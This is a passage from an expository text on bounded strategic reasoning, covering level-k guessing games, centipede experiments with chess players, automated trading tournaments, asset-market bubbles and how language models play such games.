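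The players in this model can easily calculate a best reply, but they fail to imagine the other player taking the same steps. This weakness is different from being unable to solve the equations of an auction.

Alaoui and Penta tested the model with a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and if both name the same number, each gets an extra 10. A player who ignores strategy names 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, so nearly every number corresponds to a single level of reasoning.

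The experimenters sorted students by degree subject or test score, told them which group their opponent came from, and varied the bonus. Students played at higher levels when the bonus was larger and when they thought their opponent was more sophisticated. The opponent's group mattered more when the bonus was small. A trader who has studied people playing for small stakes may therefore underestimate how many steps they reason when the stakes are large.

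Those treatments could not show how many students had reached the limit of their own reasoning. In *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2017) therefore taught students the game's strategy, without telling them how people actually play, and then matched them with opponents who had not had the lesson. A student who had been playing below her own limit because of her opinion of the others would have no reason to change her number, so a student who moved to a higher level must have learned something she could use.

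They also raised one player's bonus while matching her with a choice someone else had already made in a low-bonus game against another player. The opponent's reasoning was unchanged, so any change in hers had to come from her own stronger incentive. Among their 180 students in Barcelona, many had reached the limit of their own reasoning when they faced opponents they considered more sophisticated, and many also took account of the other person's incentive to think. Neither limited ability nor beliefs about opponents alone can explain how many steps the students reasoned.

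### Guesses against graduate students and computers

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) varied the opponents in the guessing game. Undergraduates played in groups of eight for a $10 prize. In one version, 91 of them played against each other. In another, 99 undergraduates each joined seven economics graduate students who had training in such games and had already guessed. In a third, 85 undergraduates each faced seven computers, knowing that the computers would pick numbers at random.

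Players who face computers have no doubt about their opponents. The computers' guesses average 50, so the natural guess is 31.8 after allowing for the player's own effect on the average. A player with unlimited computing power would guess about that, and so would anyone who can reason one step. Compared with students who played each other, students who faced computers tended to make less sophisticated guesses, and those who faced graduate students tended to make more sophisticated ones. The share who could take at least one step was about half in all three versions, so the shift came from people who could reason and were adjusting to their opponents.

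Another 54 students made eight guesses each, for groups that ranged from seven computers to seven graduate students. Slightly more than half seemed to guess at random throughout. The rest lowered their guesses as graduate students replaced computers.

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models also can't predict on their own what an undergraduate will do when she knows that her graduate student opponents are better than she is, because players in these models never imagine anyone above their own level. Agranov and colleagues got a prediction only by adding an assumption, for instance that capable undergraduates think every graduate student is one level above them.

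### Chess players in the centipede game

The centipede game tests the same kind of belief with larger sums. In the usual version, the first player can stop and take $4, leaving $1 for the second player. If she passes, the second player can stop and take $8, leaving her $2. They take turns for up to six moves, and each pass doubles the total. If nobody stops, she gets $256 and he gets $64.

On the last move he earns $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so he should stop. Foreseeing that, she should stop one move earlier and take $64 instead of the $32 he would leave her. The same reasoning runs back to the first move, where the equilibrium has her take the $4. But she doesn't need much doubt about him to do otherwise. If he passes with probability q, she can stop on her next turn with $16, so passing is better when

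16q + 2(1 − q) > 4,

which holds if q is above 1/7. She should take the $4 only if she is at least 86 percent sure that he would stop.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had highly ranked chess players play the centipede game and found that 69 percent of first movers stopped immediately, including every grandmaster. Very few students did so in their laboratory. Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013) reports that 3 percent of games between students ended on the first move, while *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* quotes 7.5 percent for students from a table in *Field centipedes*.

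In the working-paper version of *Field Centipedes*, the equilibrium outcome was ten times as common when students faced chess players as when they faced other students, which would put it near 30 percent. The students' reasoning ability was the same against either opponent, though over ten repetitions they could learn from the opponent ending the game as well as from the opponent's reputation. Chess players were less likely to stop immediately against students than against other chess players. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the players' rationality, and their assessment of each other's rationality, mattered more than generosity.

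In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) followed the design of the field experiment as closely as they could at two American chess tournaments and got almost the opposite result. Only 3.9 percent of their 102 pairs stopped on the first move, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did. Passing was the right choice against these opponents, since first movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have taken by stopping.

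The same people also played a game that tests backward reasoning without requiring them to trust or predict their opponent. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. In 57 percent of pairs, someone secured the win at 10. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23, up to 89, and only 13 percent of pairs found the solution on the first move.

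Fifteen people made no mistake in either version. Together they had ten chances to stop on the first move of the centipede game, and they passed every time. They could clearly reason backwards, so they passed because of what they expected of the other player or what they wanted. Some of the passing in the game was certainly not strategic, because 37 percent of players who reached the last move passed and gave up $64 for nothing.

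Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament chess players are used to cooperating, since they sometimes agree to draws or to split prize money. That doesn't explain why the chess players in the other experiment stopped so early. Still, the two studies support a practical rule for a first mover with unlimited computing power. The threshold of 1/7 favours passing unless she has good evidence that people like her opponent stop, and knowing that he plays chess isn't enough.

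### Language models against people, experts and each other

Language models have now played many of these games, and a trader may face them as opponents or want to use them to predict how people will play. Alekseenko and colleagues repeated 16 guessing-game experiments with five models, collecting 50 answers per model for each experiment. They told each model who its opponents were and that it had the same skills and knowledge as they did. The models usually guessed lower than people had, and the researchers concluded that the models assume more sophistication in their opponents than people do.

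A guess below the human average isn't necessarily a mistake, however, because the winning number is below the average too. It is more useful to compare the models' guesses with the target that the human guesses imply:

| Opponents, in games of 18 players | Human average | Implied target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
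| Students of various faculties, target half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| The same, target two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

By this measure, Llama 4 Maverick overestimated people in all four cases. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini underestimated them in three of the four by guessing too high, and Claude Sonnet 4 came within 3 points of the target in three. The test is imperfect because a model told that it shares its opponents' abilities may be trying to imitate them as well as beat them.

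The models' guesses depended heavily on how their opponents were described. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.4 on average against people described as scoring high on a test of careful thinking, and 24.9 against people described as scoring low. Paraphrasing the instructions also raised GPT-4o mini's average for the second row of the table from 22.2 to 33.5. In the two-player game, none of the five models identified 0 as the dominant choice. Larger Llama models mostly guessed lower than smaller ones, so a forecast made for one size may not suit another.

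Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to play against humans, against other AI models, and against AI models like themselves, 50 times each. The 21 models that clearly distinguished between people and machines had a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. A guess of 20 implies an expected human average of 30, which is close to what the economics students guessed but somewhat overestimates how far Nagel's students reasoned.

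The models predicted each other less accurately. The 21 averaged 5.4 against other AI models, and among the remaining seven, GPT-3.5 Turbo's median was 50 whoever it faced and Claude 3 Haiku's was 33. If all 28 played in one game, the average would be about 9 and the target about 6, so the twelve models whose median was 0 would be guessing too low. They don't account for weaker models, just as an equilibrium player doesn't account for naive people. Kim reads the lower guesses against similar models as a sign of self-awareness, but a model could lower its guess simply because the words "AI models" suggest clever opponents.

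*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found less sophisticated reasoning, placing its agents between level 0 and level 1, below human players. But the agents' guesses moved towards equilibrium with repetition, as people's do.

People make the same assumption about machines. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants in a paid experiment guessed lower against ChatGPT and Claude than against other people, and more of them chose 0. Early versions of both models had chosen 50. The error lost participants no money, because in a three-player game where the other two guess 50, any lower number wins. If the organisers had charged for distance from the target, those who chose 0 would have paid heavily.

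Models may also respond differently from people once a game is under way. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a game where four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token put into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing benefits the group but leaves the contributor with fewer tokens. People typically give about half at first and less in later rounds. At every model size, contributions stayed level or rose. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not defect in the last round when Teo told them which round it was.

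According to Teo, a model picks a level of reasoning to suit the type of game and keeps to it, without revising its beliefs between rounds. If so, the model would be easy to predict after a few rounds, whereas a person might have changed her behaviour by then. Qwen 2.5 is an old family of fairly small models, though, and Teo notes that other models in a 2026 benchmark did defect in the last round of games with a known end.

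### When a forecast goes one step too far

Overestimating an opponent can hurt a player as much as underestimating one. The Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide a budget among several contests, is a clear example. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the game for a series of tournaments. Two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match.

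A simple candidate makes 11 trips to every state. A second candidate, who expects this, makes 20 trips to each of five states, ignores the other four, and wins by five to four. A third, who expects the second's plan, makes 21 trips to four of those five states and 4 trips to each of the states the second ignored, and wins by eight to one. But the third candidate would lose to the simple one by five to four, despite reasoning two steps further, because they would win only the four states with 21 trips.

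The tournaments included more than 200 people and strategies from several language models. People took all ten top places, even when there were as many model strategies as human ones. The models' allocations tended to be simple and stereotyped. Reasoning to the right depth helped, but shallower or deeper reasoning gave no clear advantage over primitive strategies. People hardly changed their allocations when models were added, and the winner of the all-human tournament also won the first mixed one with the same allocation. A forecast based on how these people had played each other would have worked nearly as well in the mixed tournaments.

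Cutler and Staelin, in *When it Pays to Think about the Competition, and When it Doesn't*, simulated how much such misjudgements hurt players in games where they take turns and each can see only a certain number of moves ahead. Mistakes about an opponent's skill did less harm when the opponent was more skilled. A player who sees further than her opponent needs to know where he stops looking, but one who sees less far can't use a precise estimate of his foresight because she can't follow his plans past her own horizon. In the simulations, a tendency to underestimate opponents could still help when thinking used up resources, but this reason doesn't apply to a trader with unlimited computing power.

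### The level-0 rule in an auction

In the guessing game, most researchers agree that level 0 averages 50. In the two-person auction the choice is less obvious, and it can decide the whole forecast. Suppose that level-0 traders name any price between 0 and 1 at random. For a level-1 buyer this is the same as a seller who asks her cost, because costs are spread evenly over the same range, so he bids 2v/3. A level-1 seller asks 2c/3 + 1/3. Each higher level replies to the one below, and a buyer with value 0.9 bids

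0.600, 0.711, 0.674, 0.686

at levels 1 to 4, closing in on the equilibrium bid of 0.683 from alternate sides. The difference between levels 1 and 2 is large enough that a trader who gets the level wrong by one may move his bid in the wrong direction.

Suppose instead that level-0 traders always name 0.5 because it is round and looks fair. The best replies to that price form the fixed-price equilibrium at 0.5, and further reasoning never leads away from it. Alaoui and Penta note that this happens whenever the starting point is itself an equilibrium. The theory gives no reason to prefer the random start to the round number, so the trader has to find out how people in that market begin to think about a price.

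*On Markov Games Played by Bayesian and Boundedly-Rational Players*, by Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi, avoids a level-0 rule by looking for an equilibrium among players whose beliefs about each other's beliefs stop at a fixed depth. Each player's strategy must be a best reply to the others' strategies, which must be simple enough for that player to understand. This excludes some Bayes-Nash equilibria because they require beliefs of infinite depth, and some games have no such bounded equilibrium. The modeller still has to make an arbitrary choice, but it is now about the players' types, which specify their beliefs, rather than the starting rule.

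### Fit and forecast

Any of these models can easily fit a single average. Nagel's students guessed 36.7 on average when the target was two thirds of the average. A cognitive hierarchy with a τ of about 1.12 matches that, as does a quantal response equilibrium with a suitable λ. A population in which half the players guess 50, and the other half are perfectly rational and know that the first half will do so, comes close with an average of 37.5. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of choices in a single game, unless the modeller restricts the errors in advance.

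A second game, in which Nagel set the target at half the average, is harder to predict. With parameters fitted to the first game, the cognitive hierarchy predicts an average of 30.9, and quantal response with the squared-distance payoff predicts 33.1. Her students averaged 27.1. The conventional τ of 1.5, which came from other games, gives a closer prediction of 26.7, but its prediction of 33.5 for the first game is too low.

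These errors seem less serious for a player with unlimited computing power. In the second game, she would have guessed 15.4 using the fitted cognitive hierarchy model and 16.6 using the fitted quantal response model. The target was about 13.5, so both guesses would have been closer than the equilibrium guess of 0. A crude model of people can be good enough to play well against a crowd because individual quirks average out.

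For games that differ more, the evidence is mixed. Alaoui and Penta set their model's one free parameter using one of Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's experiments and found that the model then matched the results of several others, including coordination games and matching pennies. But Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber found that people's levels vary across families of games, so a person who reasons three steps in a guessing game may reason only one in an auction. Even a small change to a game can affect how far people reason, as with the chess players who solved the race to 100 when the winning totals were multiples of ten but missed the solution when they weren't.

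The danger is greatest with a single opponent. If a seller has asked 0.5 three times, then habit, reasoning that started from that price and the fixed-price equilibrium all explain her asks equally well. They predict different asks only when something changes, such as the stakes, her opinion of the buyer or the range of possible costs. A buyer who has settled on one explanation too early will then make a confident mistake. He can protect himself by weighting several explanations by how often each has been right about other sellers, then choosing the bid with the highest weighted average profit.

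## Evidence from trading tournaments and experimental markets

Researchers can rarely tell from a single seller's past asks why she chose them. But when they run a whole market, they can fill it with programs whose rules they know, or tell human traders exactly what kind of opponents they face.

### The Santa Fe tournament

In the tournament that Miller and colleagues began at the Santa Fe Institute in 1990, 30 programs competed for $10,000 in prizes by trading imaginary tokens. Each buyer had a private list of up to four redemption values, the amounts it would receive for its first token, its second and so on. Each seller had a private list of costs. The lists stayed the same for several trading periods and then changed, so a program could use what it learned about its rivals in one period to trade in the next.

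Each period alternated between bidding steps and trading steps. In a bidding step, all the buyers and sellers could name prices at once, and the highest bid and lowest offer became the standing prices. In a trading step, the buyer and seller who held the standing prices could each accept the other's price. If both accepted, a random draw decided which of the two prices applied. A trade cancelled both standing prices. Without a trade, they remained until someone made a higher bid or a lower offer.

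A sample game in the Santa Fe Institute's documentation shows the main difficulty. A seller has four tokens that cost her 100, 200, 300 and 400. She opens at 410, then comes down to 350, but a rival offers 330. In the third bidding step she makes the lowest offer, 250, and the highest bid has risen to 175. She can accept 175 and earn 75, or hold out in the hope of selling at 250 and earning 150. If she holds out, a rival may undercut her in the next step and take the sale, so she accepts 175.

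Miller and colleagues report that prices typically converged to the competitive level and that the programs collected nearly all the available gains from trade. This is weak evidence that the programs reasoned well because, as Chen and colleagues recount, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed in 1993 that traders who name random prices can also collect almost all the gains if they are simply prevented from trading at a loss. A program's own profit is therefore a better test of its strategy than the share of gains collected by the whole market. Later researchers found, however, that random traders do much worse when supply and demand are lopsided.

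A simple rule-of-thumb program by the economist Todd Kaplan earned the highest profits. Rust and colleagues found that it significantly outperformed programs that predicted prices statistically, optimised explicitly or used sophisticated learning methods. But Chen and Tai point out that other simple programs, which like the winner never adapted, predicted, optimised or randomised, sometimes did badly.

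### How Kaplan's program won

*BSE* (2018), which describes a free market simulator, says that Kaplan's program spent most of its time doing nothing and then came in to "steal the deal". This is now known as sniping. A buyer who follows the strategy in the Santa Fe market proceeds roughly as follows:

1. He makes no bids at first and watches the standing bid and offer.
2. He acts when the standing offer is lower than any price in the previous period, when the gap between bid and offer has become small, or when time is running out.
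3. He then bids high enough to take over the standing bid, because only its holder may accept the standing offer.
4. In the next trading step he accepts the offer, provided that it leaves him a profit.

Suppose the other traders have narrowed the gap to a bid of 180 and an offer of 200, and neither side accepts. The sniper bids 200. If nobody bids more, he holds the standing bid and can buy at 200, though the seller may accept his bid first at the same price. He gets the token for about what the other buyer would have paid, without having made any of the earlier bids that brought the seller down from 400. Because he stayed silent until then, the sellers also learned nothing from him about how much he would pay.

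The strategy works only if other traders negotiate. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (2011) calls it a parasite strategy because it relied on other programs to find a stable price. If every trader waits for the gap to narrow, the gap never narrows, and they all either rush to trade in the last few steps or miss their chance.

Sniping can lose its advantage as more traders adopt it. Suppose traders meet in pairs, and two hagglers earn 5 each. When a haggler meets a sniper, the haggler earns 4 and the sniper earns 6. Two snipers waste most of the session and earn only 2 each.

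| Share of snipers in the market | Average for a haggler | Average for a sniper |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| One third | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| 50 percent | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 90 percent | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Even a trader with unlimited computing power can't choose between the two strategies without knowing how many others are sniping.

Simulations with real trading programs show a similar pattern. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes a study in which traders gradually switched to whichever program was earning more. Kaplan's program outperformed the others when the programs were about equally common. As its users became the majority, the market became inefficient, and the program's popularity rose and fell in a cycle.

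### A missing benchmark

The tournament shows that the ranking of strategies depended on who else was trading, as one would expect from premise 1 of the argument for deviating. It doesn't show that Kaplan's program beat a Bayes-Nash equilibrium strategy, because nobody had one to enter. It may not even show a deviation from equilibrium. Waiting can be rational among able traders too, since an early offer gives away information, and traders in Wilson's equilibrium model also delay.

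Researchers have since found a partial substitute for the missing equilibrium. They choose a few programs, simulate every possible mixture of them, record the average profits and look for an equilibrium in the resulting table. Phelps, McBurney and Parsons calculate in *A Novel Method for Strategy Acquisition* that the table for a market with ten traders and three programs needs only 66 entries, because only the number of traders using each program matters.

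In the haggling example, a market with one third snipers is an equilibrium of this kind, because no trader can gain by switching to the other program. But the table covers only haggling and sniping, and a program outside it, such as one that haggles early and snipes late, might earn more than either. Phelps and colleagues make a similar point about programs that evolve by competing with each other. The survivors may be best replies to one another and still lose to a strategy nobody has tried, or to one that died out earlier because it faced different competition.

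They also caution that an equilibrium strategy is not always the best one to play. Their own method therefore searches for strategies that traders are likely to adopt, rather than ones that do reasonably well against everybody.

### Later contests between programs

Kaplan's program lost its lead when researchers changed the competition. In 2001 Gerald Tesauro and Rajarshi Das of IBM compared several programs in two kinds of test. In one, a single trader used a different program from everyone else, which directly tests whether a trader profits by deviating alone. In the other, two programs had equal numbers of traders. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* says that two adaptive programs, ZIP and GD, did better than Kaplan's in both. ZIP adjusts its profit margin in response to market activity, and GD is Gjerstad and Dickhaut's program.

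Chen and Tai tested Kaplan's program under trading rules based on those of the Santa Fe tournament, with four buyers and four sellers drawn at random from 11 strategies. They ran 1,000 of these markets for 1,000 trading days each. They used separate bidding steps so that a program couldn't win by calculating faster. GD earned the most on average. Fixed rules of thumb, including Kaplan's, generally earned middling profits. Traders who always named their true values earned less but had steadier results.

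GD's success is good evidence for the practical argument for deviating. The program uses other traders' past behaviour to predict what they will accept and responds accordingly, without calculating an equilibrium or assuming that anyone else is playing one. However, its profits varied more than those of the simpler strategies, so a risk-averse trader might have preferred one of them.

Chen and Tai added a trader that evolved its own rules. It kept a population of strategies, used one each day, and bred new ones from those that had earned the most. With a population of 50, it overtook GD. With only 5, its rules shrank to almost the simplest form possible, but it still improved greatly by replacing them as the market changed. The trader needed hundreds of days, and sometimes more than a thousand, to do well. A trader with unlimited computing power would still face part of this delay. She could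 search through the possible rules at once, but she would have to wait to see how her opponents behaved.

Small details can also overturn these rankings. Chen and Tai warn that adding a fixed amount to a winning strategy's price might make it one of the worst. They had to modify several programs to fit their market, so the contest compared particular versions of the programs more than the ideas behind them.

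Of these contests, the largest was the one in which the favourite did worst. Cliff (2019), in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, ran over 3.4 million simulated sessions to examine that favourite, a program called Adaptive-Aggressive (AA). Earlier studies had found AA better than human traders, ZIP and an improved version of GD. Daniel Vach had raised doubts in 2015 by finding that either AA or the improved GD could come out ahead, depending on how many traders used each. Cliff therefore varied the mixture of AA, ZIP, random traders and "Shaver", a program that improves the best price by a penny whenever it can do so without a loss.

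AA did as well as its reputation suggested when supply and demand were fixed or changed only in occasional jumps, but its performance fell sharply when they varied continuously. In sessions where price movements followed the history of a real asset, it always did worse than simpler strategies. Over the whole study, ZIP and Shaver routinely beat it.

Cliff blames a habit of repeating one style of experiment. Vernon Smith introduced the design in 1962, and later researchers kept to it so that they could compare results. Their programs became very good at that market and less good at others. AA's main difficulty was the moving price rather than misjudging its opponents. Cliff tested a modified version of AA because the original didn't suit an order book, the list of bids and offers that a modern exchange displays. But his results support Vach's earlier finding that AA's lead depends on how many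 other traders are using it.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji reported in 2025 that trading programs trained by trial and error can learn to restrain their trading and earn more than they would in competition, even though they never communicate. A program can therefore earn more than the one-shot equilibrium payoff without exploiting anyone's mistakes, provided the other programs also restrain their trading.

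### A strategy built from equilibria

The Trading Agent Competition, which began in 2000, was better suited to equilibrium analysis. In its travel game, eight programs each assembled trips for eight clients by buying flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets in many auctions at once. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* reports that most designers in the first year found it best to delay serious bidding until the end of the game. The organisers later made the hotel auctions close at unpredictable times.

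In the 2001 game, a program called livingagents benefited from the other programs' caution. It chose its clients' trips at the start, based on past prices, then bid very high for the hotel rooms it needed. Successful bidders paid only the lowest winning bid, so the rooms stayed cheap as long as the other programs bid carefully. If several programs had used the same plan, they would have driven prices far above what the rooms were worth.

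Ioannis Vetsikas, Nicholas Jennings and Bart Selman took a more theoretical approach. They calculated Bayes-Nash equilibria for simpler auctions, including ones that sell several identical items, and used the solutions to generate bidding strategies for the travel game. They used one of these strategies successfully in the 2005 competition, which is evidence that equilibrium analysis can help practical traders. A designer who can't solve a whole contest may still be able to solve part of it, and that solution may be a better starting point than a guess.

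The program's success is weaker evidence that traders should play the equilibrium of the whole game, because nobody knew what that equilibrium was. An equilibrium strategy for one hotel auction assumes that the bidder knows what a room is worth, but in the travel game a room's worth depended on whether the client could also get a flight and the other nights. The program's success therefore came partly from how it combined the separate auctions, and one good tournament can't show how much of it came from equilibrium bidding within them.

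### Telling people that some opponents are truthful

Possajennikov and Saran tested whether people change their strategies when they doubt others, which contests between programs can't show. They had 272 students in Nottingham play the two-person sealed-bid auction. Sellers' costs were 10 or 70, and buyers' values were 30 or 90, with each amount equally likely. Students played 40 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner, and switched roles every ten rounds. In half the sessions, the experimenters told students they had a one in four chance of facing a computer that always named its true cost or value.

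That chance should matter a great deal in one of the auction's equilibria. In this equilibrium, without any computers, low-value buyers and low-cost sellers name 30, while high-value buyers and high-cost sellers name 70. Every worthwhile trade takes place, but a buyer with value 30 trades only with low-cost sellers, at a price of 30, so he earns nothing.

When truthful computers are added, the buyer faces a computer seller that asks 10 in one round out of eight. If he bids 30, the price in that round is 20 and he earns 10, an average of 1.25 a round. If he bids 10, he loses his trades with human sellers, which earned him nothing, and his profit from the computer rises to 20, an average of 2.5 a round. His best bid therefore drops from 30 to 10. The same would be true if the chance of meeting a computer were one in a hundred, because losing the trades with human sellers would still not reduce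 his profit.

The students didn't respond this way. When the gains from trade were largest, their offers would have matched other students' offers 85 percent of the time without computers and 86 percent with computers. For a high-value buyer and a high-cost seller, the figures were 55 and 53 percent, and for a low-value buyer and a low-cost seller, both were 44 percent. A second set of costs and values, chosen to make the efficient equilibrium more attractive, didn't clearly change behaviour either.

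Several things could explain this. The students had never settled on the efficient equilibrium, where a small doubt has its largest effect. Some may already have expected a few people to bid truthfully, as about a tenth had done in an earlier experiment. They also learned only the result of each round, not whether they had faced a computer. Possajennikov and Saran found that students tended to repeat what had worked and to move gradually towards a best reply to past offers. A learning model that started from level-1 reasoning fitted their choices better than equilibrium did.

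An unlimited trader would face opponents like these students, though their behaviour doesn't show what she would do herself. A modeller who treated the truthful computers as types in a larger game, and assumed that everyone else would adjust to them, would have wrongly predicted a change. An unlimited trader would do better to respond to the offers people actually make.

### Suspicion in asset markets

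Buyers in an asset market, unlike those in the auctions discussed so far, may plan to resell what they buy, so they can profit from other people's mistakes. Most experiments on this use a design that Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams introduced in 1988. In a typical version, a share pays a random dividend averaging 24 cents in each of 15 periods and is then worthless, and all the traders know this. The share's fundamental value, which is the expected total of its remaining dividends, therefore starts at $3.60 and falls by 24 cents each period. Yet prices often rise well above that value and crash near the end.

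A trader who understands all this may still have good reason to pay too much. With six dividends left, the share is worth $1.44. Suppose the price is $1.68, and she thinks that next period she can sell for $2.00 with probability q or, failing that, for the fundamental value of $1.20. Including the dividend, buying is worthwhile when

0.24 + 2.00q + 1.20(1 − q) > 1.68,

which holds if q is above 0.3. She needs only a moderate suspicion that others will overpay, or that others will expect others to overpay.

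A bubble doesn't prove that anyone reasoned this way. In 2001 Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott barred traders from reselling shares, so nobody could profit by finding a more foolish buyer. Some people still paid more than a share could be worth. They must have been confused about its value or wanted something to do.

In a 2017 study, *It is Not Just Confusion!*, Eizo Akiyama, Nobuyuki Hanaki and Ryuichiro Ishikawa separated the effect of confusion from the effect of doubt about what other traders would do. In some of their markets, six people traded with each other. In others, one person traded with five computers, knowing that the computers would trade at the fundamental value. That person had no reason to doubt what the others would do, so a price forecast far from the fundamental value showed confusion. The difference in forecasts between the two kinds of market measured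 the effect of doubt.

Confusion and doubt about others contributed about equally to the median first forecast's distance from the fundamental value. The effect of doubt was larger among people with a perfect score on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers, and wasn't statistically significant among people with low scores. This is some of the best evidence for the argument, because the people who reasoned most carefully adjusted most to the presence of other people. But the forecasts were made before trading, so they don't show how much those people earned by acting on them.

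Stephen Cheung, Morten Hedegaard and Stefan Palan studied the same question in 2014 by training people to understand how the share's value declines. Some groups knew that everyone in the market had received the training, and others didn't. Making the training public knowledge had an important effect of its own in bringing prices closer to the fundamental value, which suggests that confusion was not the only cause of mispricing. A trained trader who doesn't know that the others are trained may still expect them to overpay.

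Public knowledge can matter even when the other traders are programs. In 2006, Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt added programs to a market of human traders. The programs traded only to profit from inconsistent prices. Prices were more efficient when people knew about the programs than when they didn't. When people didn't know, the market was less efficient than one with no programs. Grossklags and Schmidt found no clear effect on the individual behaviour they measured, so it is less clear how the information affected the market.

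Language models seem to behave more like the computers in Akiyama's experiment than like the people. In 2025 Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues put several models into a Smith-type market, with copies of themselves and with other models. The models generally priced the share near its fundamental value, produced only weak bubbles and varied less in their strategies than people do. A trader with unlimited computing power who expected to resell to such models at an inflated price would probably be wrong.

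But how language models trade depends on their instructions. Also in 2025, Alejandro Lopez-Lira assigned them roles, such as value investor or follower of price trends, and found that they consistently kept to them. His simulated markets did produce bubbles. Knowing that the other traders are language models therefore isn't enough to predict how they will trade.

### Trades that should not happen

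Experiments on Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem provide another test. People in these experiments trade when, according to the theorem, rational traders would not, and suspicion is only one possible reason.

Suppose an object is worth the same to a buyer and a seller, and that its value is the average of two numbers between 0 and 100. Each trader sees one of the numbers, and they trade at a price of 50 if both agree. A buyer who sees 60 may reason that the seller's number averages 50, so the object is worth 55 and he should buy. A seller who reasons the same way will sell whenever her number is below 50. Her number is then 25 on average, so the buyer pays 50 for an object worth 42.5 on average. Economists call the buyer's beliefs "cursed", after the winner's curse, because he has overlooked that she sells only when her number is low.

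A careful buyer who suspects that the seller is naive will agree to trade only if his number is above 75. If it is 80, the object is worth 52.5 on average when a naive seller agrees. If able sellers refuse to trade, he pays nothing when he meets one, so even a tiny chance of meeting a naive seller is enough for him to agree. A trade could therefore result from the buyer's own mistake or from his correct response to the seller's mistake, and an observer who saw only the trade could not tell which.

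Juan Carrillo and Thomas Palfrey ran a similar experiment in 2011, using two trading procedures and two rules for how the object's value depended on private information. People traded between 19 and 35 percent of the time, although equilibrium theory predicted no trade. They changed their strategies in recognisable ways when the rule or the procedure changed. A model with cursed beliefs explained only part of the pattern. The result is a reason not to assume that every departure from equilibrium is a clever response to other people's limits.

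Experience weakens both explanations. In another experiment from 2011, Marco Angrisani, Antonio Guarino, Steffen Huck and Nathan Larson found that people came closer to the no-trade outcome as they saw the results of their trades, rather than reaching it by thinking about the problem in advance. A trader who relied on naive opponents would have had her best opportunities early.

### Riding a bubble

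On a real exchange, a trader who thinks an asset is overpriced may sell it at once or hold it, hoping to sell later at a higher price. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier showed in 2003 why a fully rational trader might hold. In their model, an asset's price grows faster than cash would, and at some unknown date it begins to exceed the asset's true value. Rational traders discover this one after another, and none knows how many others found out earlier. Less sophisticated investors keep the price up until a certain share of the rational traders have sold, and then it falls to the true value.

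A rational trader gains by holding for as long as the price keeps growing, but risks being caught in the crash. She should sell when the two balance:

chance of a crash per month × loss in a crash = extra growth per month.

Suppose that the price in a bubble grows 5 percent a month faster than cash, that news of the bubble takes 20 months to reach every rational trader, and that the bubble bursts when half of them have sold. Each trader waits the same length of time after finding out before she sells. If the bubble hasn't burst when a trader is about to sell, she knows she was among the first half to learn of it. If the bubble was equally likely to have started at any time, the chance of a crash is now about one tenth per month. She should therefore hold until a crash would cost her 50 percent, because her expected monthly loss, a tenth of 50 percent, then equals the 5 percent she gains by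 holding.

If the true value grows only as fast as cash, the price reaches twice the true value after about 14 months. Half the rational traders know of the bubble after 10 months, so each of them holds the asset for about 4 months after learning that it is overpriced. If all the rational traders had found out at the same moment, and had known this, each would have wanted to sell slightly before the others, and the bubble would have burst immediately.

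This resembles the argument for deviating, except that the rational traders don't doubt each other's reasoning. They are uncertain about when the others learned of the bubble, and they count on the less sophisticated investors to keep supporting the price. A defender of equilibrium can also point out that their strategies form an equilibrium of the model, which includes those investors from the start. The model does show that rational traders need not always push prices back towards true values.

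Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel looked for this behaviour in the technology boom of 1998 to 2000. They examined the shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers, using the quarterly reports that large investment managers must file in the United States. The funds held a larger proportion of technology shares than the market as a whole. They tended to reduce their holdings of individual shares before the prices collapsed, and their technology holdings did better than comparable investments. Brunnermeier and Nagel concluded that the managers had knowingly ridden the bubble.

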